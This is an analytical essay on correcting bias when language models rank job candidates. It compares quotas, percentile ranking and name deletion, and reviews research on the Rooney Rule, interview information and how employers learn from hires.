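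In the eight-candidate example, the applicants worth 10 and 9 each rank first in their group, and those worth 8 and 7 each rank second. Breaking ties by score gives 10, 9, 8, 7, the same order as rounding the quota down. Breaking them in group B's favour gives 9, 10, 7, 8, the same order as rounding it up.

Percentile ranking therefore relies on the same assumptions as the quota: the groups are equally good, the scores rank each group's members correctly, and the labels are right. The main difference is that the quota sets only a minimum. If the model overrates group B, the quota changes nothing, while percentile ranking brings the group down to its share.

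The table compares the methods on the eight-candidate shortlist. In the second row, names halve group B's scores and other clues reduce them by a further 40%. The best possible total is 34 in the first three rows and 31 in the last.

| Situation | No correction | Names deleted or averaged | Proportional prefix quota | Percentiles within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names cause the whole markdown | 27 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
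| Names and other clues both cause it | 27 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Names make the model overrate group B by a factor of 1.7 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 34 |
| No bias, and group B is worth 7, 4, 2 and 1 | 31 | 31 | 29 | 29 |

Deleting or averaging names does no harm in the last row because the scores still reflect real differences between the résumés. The quota and the percentiles treat those differences as bias. A swap that changed everything in a person's record that depends on their group, not just the name, might do so too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that giving people the same result after such a swap comes close to selecting equally from both groups.

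### What a single score can't do

All of these corrections except percentile ranking give each candidate a score that doesn't depend on who else applied. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that sorting by such a score can't always achieve the best trade-off between utility and fairness. The paper measures unfairness by multiplying each candidate's utility by the weight of their position in the ranking, averaging the results within each group, and taking the difference between the two averages.

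Suppose one candidate from group A and two from group B are all worth 1, and the three positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The two from group B get the same score because they are equally good, so the one from group A must rank above both or below both. The gap between the groups' average position weights is 0.43 if he ranks above them and 0.32 if he ranks below. Placing him between them would reduce the gap to 0.12 without any loss of utility, but scoring each person separately can't produce that order. Singh and colleagues prove that adding independent randomness to the scores doesn't solve the problem either.

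They got better results by building the list one position at a time. Their simplest method sorts each group by utility and fills each position from whichever group gives the better trade-off so far, much as a ranker does under a prefix quota. A more thorough version keeps several partial rankings at once. They tested it on lists of eight, which are short enough to check every possible order. The thorough version came close to the best possible trade-offs, and scoring ended up much further from them.

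This is a good argument for quotas if the employer values an even spread of attention for its own sake. It doesn't apply to an employer that cares only about latent utility, because sorting by an accurate score gives that employer the best possible ranking. Singh and colleagues also assume that the ranker knows each candidate's true value or can learn it, so their methods wouldn't recover quality that a biased score has hidden.

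### When the employer can't change the model

A stronger argument for a quota is that many employers can't change the software they use. If a vendor supplies only a ranked list, the employer can't edit the model and may not be able to change the prompt or the information the model reads. Kleinberg and Raghavan's word "unable" describes such an employer quite well. The employer needs only the list and the group labels to apply a quota.

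A quota is also easier to check than a correction. A board or regulator can count the people on a shortlist, but someone has to run tests to verify that a correction works, and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the prompt. The quota can stay the same through these changes, as long as the model keeps underrating the same group.

Adding a quota after correcting the scores guards against any remaining bias. This loses little expected quality on a long list, but on a very short one it lowers expected quality if little bias remains.

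### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have applied a prefix quota to a language model's ranking of job candidates and then measured the quality of those selected against ground truth. The case for such quotas rests on theorems, simulations with artificial bias, and separate studies of how biased and how accurate the models are.

The closest test ranked documents instead of people. *Modeling Ranking Properties with In-Context Learning* (Sinhababu, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applied FA\*IR, the prefix quota based on a statistical test, to search results ranked by GPT-4o-mini. In a collection with male and female groups, the quota made the rankings more balanced but much less relevant. On a scale from 0 to 1, relevance fell from 0.57 to 0.37 with one initial search method and from 0.65 to 0.21 with another.

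Those losses are large, but they don't show that a quota would fail to correct a biased ranking of candidates. The researchers didn't show that the model underrated one group's documents, and they didn't introduce such a bias themselves, so there may have been no bias for a quota to correct. The relevant documents may also have been unevenly divided between the groups, in which case a quota would push irrelevant ones up the list.

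Other tests of language model rankers measure only representation. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) compared six rankers on Wikipedia articles. Relevance ranged from 0.25 to 1.00 across the tests, while the measure of group balance stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, whether or not the model reasoned first. If quality can change that much while representation barely changes, measuring representation can't show whether a quota has recovered lost quality.

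Tests that treat the original scores as the truth cannot show that re-ranking improves a ranking. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), for example, gives the original ranking a perfect mark of 1, so no re-ranking can score higher.

Researchers already have most of the data for a proper test. Castleman and colleagues have pairs of résumés in which the better candidate is known. Yashwant and colleagues have synthetic candidates who do or don't match a job, each in ten versions, nine of which carry different demographic signals. A researcher could assign the signals at random, so that the groups are equally good on average, and have a model rank the candidates. They could then compare a quota with deleting names, averaging over them or doing nothing by counting the qualified people each method puts on the shortlist.

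The model would have to clearly mark one group down, or there would be little to recover. Disability is therefore a more promising subject than race or gender, because Wang and colleagues found a penalty for it in recent models.

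## What happens after the shortlist

Kleinberg and Raghavan value a shortlist by adding up the latent utility of everyone on it. But an employer that interviews four people and hires one gains only from the person it hires. The value of a reserved place therefore also depends on how many people the employer hires and how well its interviewers judge the candidates.

In the eight-candidate example, the scorer shortlists the applicants worth 10, 8, 6 and 3, and reserving one place replaces the applicant worth 3 with the one worth 9. The table gives the total value of the people the employer then hires. In the last column, the interviewers mark group B down as heavily as the scorer did.

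| People hired | No rule | Reserved place, accurate interviews | Reserved place, biased interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| 4 | 27 | 33 | 33 |

The reserved place adds 6 to the value of the shortlist, but it adds only 1 to the value of the hires if the employer hires two people, and nothing if it hires one. If the interviewers share the scorer's bias, the reserved place adds nothing unless the employer hires everyone it interviews.

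Accurate interviews also make the rule safer. If the employer interviews at least two people and hires only the best, the rule can't make the hire worse, and the threshold of β = 1.85 for a two-person shortlist no longer applies. The rule changes the list only when everyone on it belongs to group A, and it then removes the weakest of them, who would not have got the job anyway. It also recovers the whole loss from bias, because the best applicant in the pool, from whichever group, is always on the list. With 100 applicants in each group, δ = 1, two interviews and a scorer that puts all of group A first, the average hire is worth 17.7 without the rule and 25.1 with it.

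This argument assumes that the scores already rank group A perfectly. Interviews reveal new information about every candidate, so the person the rule removed might have been the best.

### The record in hiring

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite two analyses of how NFL teams hired head coaches from 2015 to 2022. About a third of the teams' interviews were with Black candidates, who got 8 of the 56 jobs. If every interview had been equally likely to lead to a job, they would have got about 19. That comparison is rough, since one sought-after candidate may have many interviews, but race was also the most statistically significant difference between the people teams hired and those they turned down.

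Black coaches got 14% of the jobs in this period, compared with about 10% between 2000 and 2002, before the rule. The numbers are too small to show a real change, and they don't show what teams would have done without the rule.

Researchers differ on the rule's wider record. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the rule has had a positive impact in various contexts. *"Soft" Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2020) reports that observers have judged it ineffective or even counterproductive. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues also cite a study of law firms in which certification under the Mansfield Rule made no noticeable difference to diversity. A count of hires can't show whether the rule led employers to choose better people.

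Employers can comply with the Rooney Rule by interviewing candidates they aren't seriously considering. Brian Flores alleges in his lawsuit that the New York Giants interviewed him for a job that was never really open to him.

Incentives can have a similar effect. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes how Facebook began giving recruiters an extra point in 2016 for each hire who added to the company's diversity. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned many of these candidates down. Many recruiters then went back to their usual methods.

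### Unequal hires without bias

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues show that equal interviews can lead to unequal hires even if nobody is biased. In their model, a firm sees a score for each candidate, chooses whom to interview, learns each interviewee's true value to the firm and hires the best. A candidate's value is

v = a + ε

where a is the score and ε is what the interview adds. Both groups are the same size and have the same distribution of v. But more of the variation in group A comes from the score, and more of the variation in group B comes from the interview. This might happen if the firm is less familiar with group B's schools and past employers, and so gives its members cautious scores closer to the average.

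In one of their examples, the score has a variance of 6 in group A and 4 in group B, and the interview has a variance of 4 in group A and 6 in group B. Suppose the firm interviews the top 3% of each group and hires a third of the people it interviews. The formulas imply that about 40% of group A's interviewees get jobs, compared with 27% of group B's. Group B gets half the interviews but only about 40% of the jobs. Many of its best members have unremarkable scores, so the firm doesn't interview them.

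Without a rule requiring equal interviews, the firm favours group A if it can hold only a few interviews per job, because that group's high scorers are the safer choice. In the researchers' simulation, with more than about four interviews per job, the firm chooses to interview more people from group B because those interviews are more likely to reveal someone exceptional. The rule then changes nothing, although the firm may still hire fewer people from group B.

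In this model, the firm already chooses its interviews as well as its information allows, so a quota can only lower the total value of its hires or leave it unchanged. The NFL's drop from a third of interviews to a seventh of jobs is much steeper than the drop from 50% to 40% in the example. Differences in information alone could explain it only if they were much larger than in the example.

The rule can also affect other employers. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues add a second firm that every candidate likes less than the first. The second firm would usually lose the best candidates to the first, so it may spend its interviews on people the first firm passed over. When the first firm adopts the rule, it starts interviewing some borderline members of group B and stops interviewing some borderline members of group A. The second firm then does the reverse, because those members of group A are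 now easier to hire.

A borderline member of group B may be worse off as a result. Suppose she would have a 40% chance of a job after an interview at the second firm, but a 25% chance at the first, where the competition is stronger. Interviewing at the first firm instead lowers her chance by 15 percentage points. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the second firm hires fewer people from group B than before when both firms are small and interview only as many people as they have jobs for. In their simulations with more interviews, the second firm also hired fewer people from group B, and in some cases so did the two firms combined.

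Fershtman and Pavan study a committee that can either reassess its current candidates or look for new ones. Suppose half of all candidates are qualified, and one assessment is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% of the time for group B. After a bad first result, a candidate from group A still has a 10% chance of being qualified, while a candidate from group B has a 30% chance, so a second assessment is worth more to the candidate from group B. If a new policy makes it easier to find other candidates, the committee may skip the second assessment, which hurts group B more than group A.

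Fershtman and Pavan prove that this loss can outweigh the benefit group B gets from a larger pool, but not that it usually does. In their model, the policy would always help group B if assessments were equally accurate for both groups. The argument applies more to policies that widen the search than to those that reserve a place on a list of fixed length.

### Algorithms that agree with the manager

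A shortlist's effect on hiring also depends on whether the manager and the algorithm use the same criteria. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) studies an algorithm that must shortlist equal numbers of men and women from a pool with more men. Neither the algorithm nor the manager is biased, and the men and women are equally good on average. To fill half the list with women, the algorithm has to accept some women with lower scores than the men it accepts.

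The share of women among hires depends on θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's. If θ is 1, the manager rejects the women the quota added, and the share is the same as without the quota. If θ is 0, a low score from the algorithm has no bearing on the manager's score, and half of the hires are women. For values in between, the share falls as θ rises.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated θ from the records of eight US technology companies, with 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs. They trained one model to predict who would pass the first screening and another to predict whom managers would pass at the first interview. Since managers had seen only the people who passed the screening, the researchers gave extra weight to those who had been unlikely to pass. They then scored every applicant with both models, and the average correlation between the two sets of scores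 was 0.43.

For jobs with fewer female than male applicants, they estimated the effect of requiring equal numbers on the shortlist:

| Jobs | θ | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
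| All | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from putting the estimated correlations into the theoretical model. The companies did not actually hire these people under a quota. The estimates assume that the quota doesn't change how managers judge candidates and that later interviews are unbiased.

The correlation θ explains less of the variation between kinds of job than one might expect. Finance and legal jobs had very different correlations but almost the same result, while engineering had the lowest share of women among its applicants. Across individual jobs, though, women made up a smaller share of hires when the correlation was higher. Near the average, an increase of 0.1 in θ lowered their share by about two percentage points.

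An algorithm whose scores are less similar to the manager's can also improve the quality of hires. If the algorithm's score and the manager's each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, their average has a correlation of 0.71 with quality when the two scores are unrelated, 0.59 when the correlation between them (θ) is 0.43, and 0.5 when they are identical, because the algorithm then adds no information. The algorithm still has to be accurate, since random scores would also be unrelated to the manager's but would produce a poor shortlist.

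Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore propose choosing equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores while keeping the manager's predicted ratings of the two groups close together. In their simulations, this produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. However, they had no data on job performance, so they generated artificial quality scores.

Their quota is larger than needed to correct a biased score. Women were 31% of the applicants, so a proportional quota would reserve 31% of the places for them. If the scorer had marked women down but ranked them correctly against each other, that quota would select the same top fraction of men and women. The women on the list would be as good as the men, and an unbiased manager would hire them at the same rate, even with a θ of 1. So the drop between shortlist and hire comes from reserving more than the group's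 share of the pool, or from bias or differences in information at the interview.

In these companies' data, women already passed the screening more often than men, so forcing the shortlist to match the pool's gender mix exactly lowered the share of women among hires. A minimum of 31% women would not have changed the shortlist.

LinkedIn's test of prefix quotas doesn't establish how much representation on a list affects later stages of hiring. Parasurama and Ipeirotis point out that it is unclear whether women received more messages or interview requests.

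They also describe two experiments in which people chose from lists with different proportions of men and women. In one, a fairer ranking helped the under-represented group for some jobs but had less effect for jobs such as helping people move house, where participants had persistent gender preferences. In the other, a more balanced list corrected biased choices for some jobs but made no difference for urologists, obstetricians or nannies.

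If hiring managers see a language model's scores and rely on them, the interview may repeat the model's bias, as in the last column of the eight-candidate table. Hiding the scores until after the interview would help keep the manager's judgement separate from the model's. Writing a manager's preferences into the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the manager's past decisions, would probably make the two judgements more alike.

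### Learning from the people the rule brings in

An employer can also learn from a reserved place that it has underrated group B, so the rule may improve later hires even if it has little effect on this year's.

In the model of Celis and colleagues, a panel multiplies group B's utilities by a number between 0 and 1, which is 1/β in the terms used here. The number varies from round to round, with an average of a/(a + b). A larger a means a stronger belief that the groups are equally good. After each round, the panel learns the true total utility of its shortlist and updates a:

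new a = old a × (true total / total score)

Suppose a is 3 and b is 7 in the eight-candidate example, so the average multiplier is 0.3. With one reserved place, the shortlist has a total score of 26.7 and turns out to be worth 33. This raises a to about 3.7 and the average multiplier to 0.35. If the same eight people applied again, the applicant worth 9 would score 3.1, just enough to beat the group A applicant worth 3 without any rule. Without a rule in the first round, the panel would have shortlisted only members of group A, found their scores correct and learned nothing about group B.

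The panel learns faster when group B makes up more of the pool. Even without the rule, it eventually learns, because an exceptional member of group B occasionally makes the shortlist.

The model makes learning easier than it would be in practice. A group B candidate's true utility is never lower than their score, so evidence can only reduce the bias. A real panel might choose someone from group B who does badly, and become more biased. The panel in the model also learns the true utility of everyone on its shortlist, while a real employer sees the job performance of only the people it hires.

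In the researchers' online experiment, 76 people each played 25 rounds, choosing 10 tiles from 100 in each round. Half the tiles were blue, and their displayed scores were about two-thirds of their true values. After each round, participants saw the true values of the tiles they had chosen, and their bonus depended on the total. In the last 15 rounds, those who had to pick at least one blue tile chose an average of 4.0 blue tiles per round, and the others chose 2.5. The best strategy was to pick about five.

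Choosing more blue tiles did not lead to better selections. Participants under the rule got 87% of the value of the best strategy, and the others got 89%. Since true values were evenly spread between 0 and 100, someone who ignored the bias and took the ten tiles with the highest displayed scores, nearly all of them red, would have got about 94%. The experiment supports the claim that the rule changes later choices, but not the claim that it improves them.

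### Underestimation that never corrects itself

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how underestimation can begin and persist without prejudice. In their model, N firms each hire one person in turn. Each firm predicts applicants' skill from their features, using shared data on everyone earlier firms hired. The two groups of applicants are identical, but firms don't know this and make separate predictions for each group, because the same reference or exam result might mean different things in each.

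If the first few people hired from group B happen to do badly, firms underrate the whole group. If each firm sees one applicant from each group, firms eventually correct the mistake, because the applicant from group A is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the one from group B. But if many applicants come from group A, at least one of them nearly always looks better, so firms stop hiring from group B and never correct their estimate. With 1,000 firms, about ten applicants from group A for each one from group B are enough for the theorem to apply.

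Komiyama and Noda measure *regret*, the total difference in skill between the people firms hired and the best people they could have hired. If firms never correct their mistake, regret grows in proportion to the number of firms, N. If they learn, it can grow roughly in proportion to √N. In that case, going from 100 firms to 10,000 would multiply total regret by 10 instead of 100, and the average loss per hire would fall by 90%.

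To study the Rooney Rule, they let each firm interview two finalists and learn something new about both. Under the rule, one finalist must come from each group. Even if firms underrate group B, its finalist sometimes does well enough at the interview to get the job, which gives later firms data about the group. Komiyama and Noda prove that regret under the rule is at most about

C√N

where C depends on the model's other parameters and grows only very slowly with N. The interviews have to be informative. If they reveal little, the finalist from group B rarely gets the job, and C becomes very large. A token interview therefore produces hardly any evidence.

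This bound compares each hire only with the best one a firm could make under the rule. Regret relative to the best choice without the rule still grows in proportion to N. When ten applicants come from group A and two from group B, the second-best in group A is often better than the best in group B, and the rule keeps that person out of the interview every time. This also explains Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a reserved place can lower quality when group B is small.

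Komiyama and Noda recommend a temporary Rooney Rule. In simulations with 1,000 firms, a permanent rule led to more regret than no rule. Dropping the rule after the first 100 firms led to less regret than either, because by then firms had collected enough data about group B.

They also propose paying firms to hire people whose skill is hard to predict, and ending the payments once there is enough data. The total cost hardly grows with the number of firms. An employer could apply the same idea to its interviews by adding a bonus to very uncertain scores.

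### When a language model can learn

These results apply to a language model only if the employer records what happens to the people it interviews and hires, then uses those records to retrain the model or recalibrate its scores. Otherwise, the managers may still learn from meeting the people in reserved places, but the next shortlist will have the same bias.

Records of managers' decisions are quick to collect but would pass on any bias the managers have, while records of job performance take longer.

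Detecting a small bias may also take many hires. If people's performance typically differs from what their scores predict by 30%, telling a β of 1.05 apart from no bias would take roughly 290 hires from each group. A name-swap audit requires no hires, so performance records are mainly useful for detecting the bias that such an audit misses.

A new version of the model may have a different bias. The employer would have to rescore old applications with the new version before using their outcomes to correct that bias. An employer that uses a vendor's model may be unable to do this.

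Reserved places also provide little evidence about whether the model ranks the members of group B correctly, because the places go to those it already ranks highest. If the model wrongly puts everyone with foreign experience near the bottom of the group, the employer may never interview those applicants and so never find the mistake. Interviewing a few applicants chosen at random, or a few whose scores are most uncertain, would provide some of the missing evidence.
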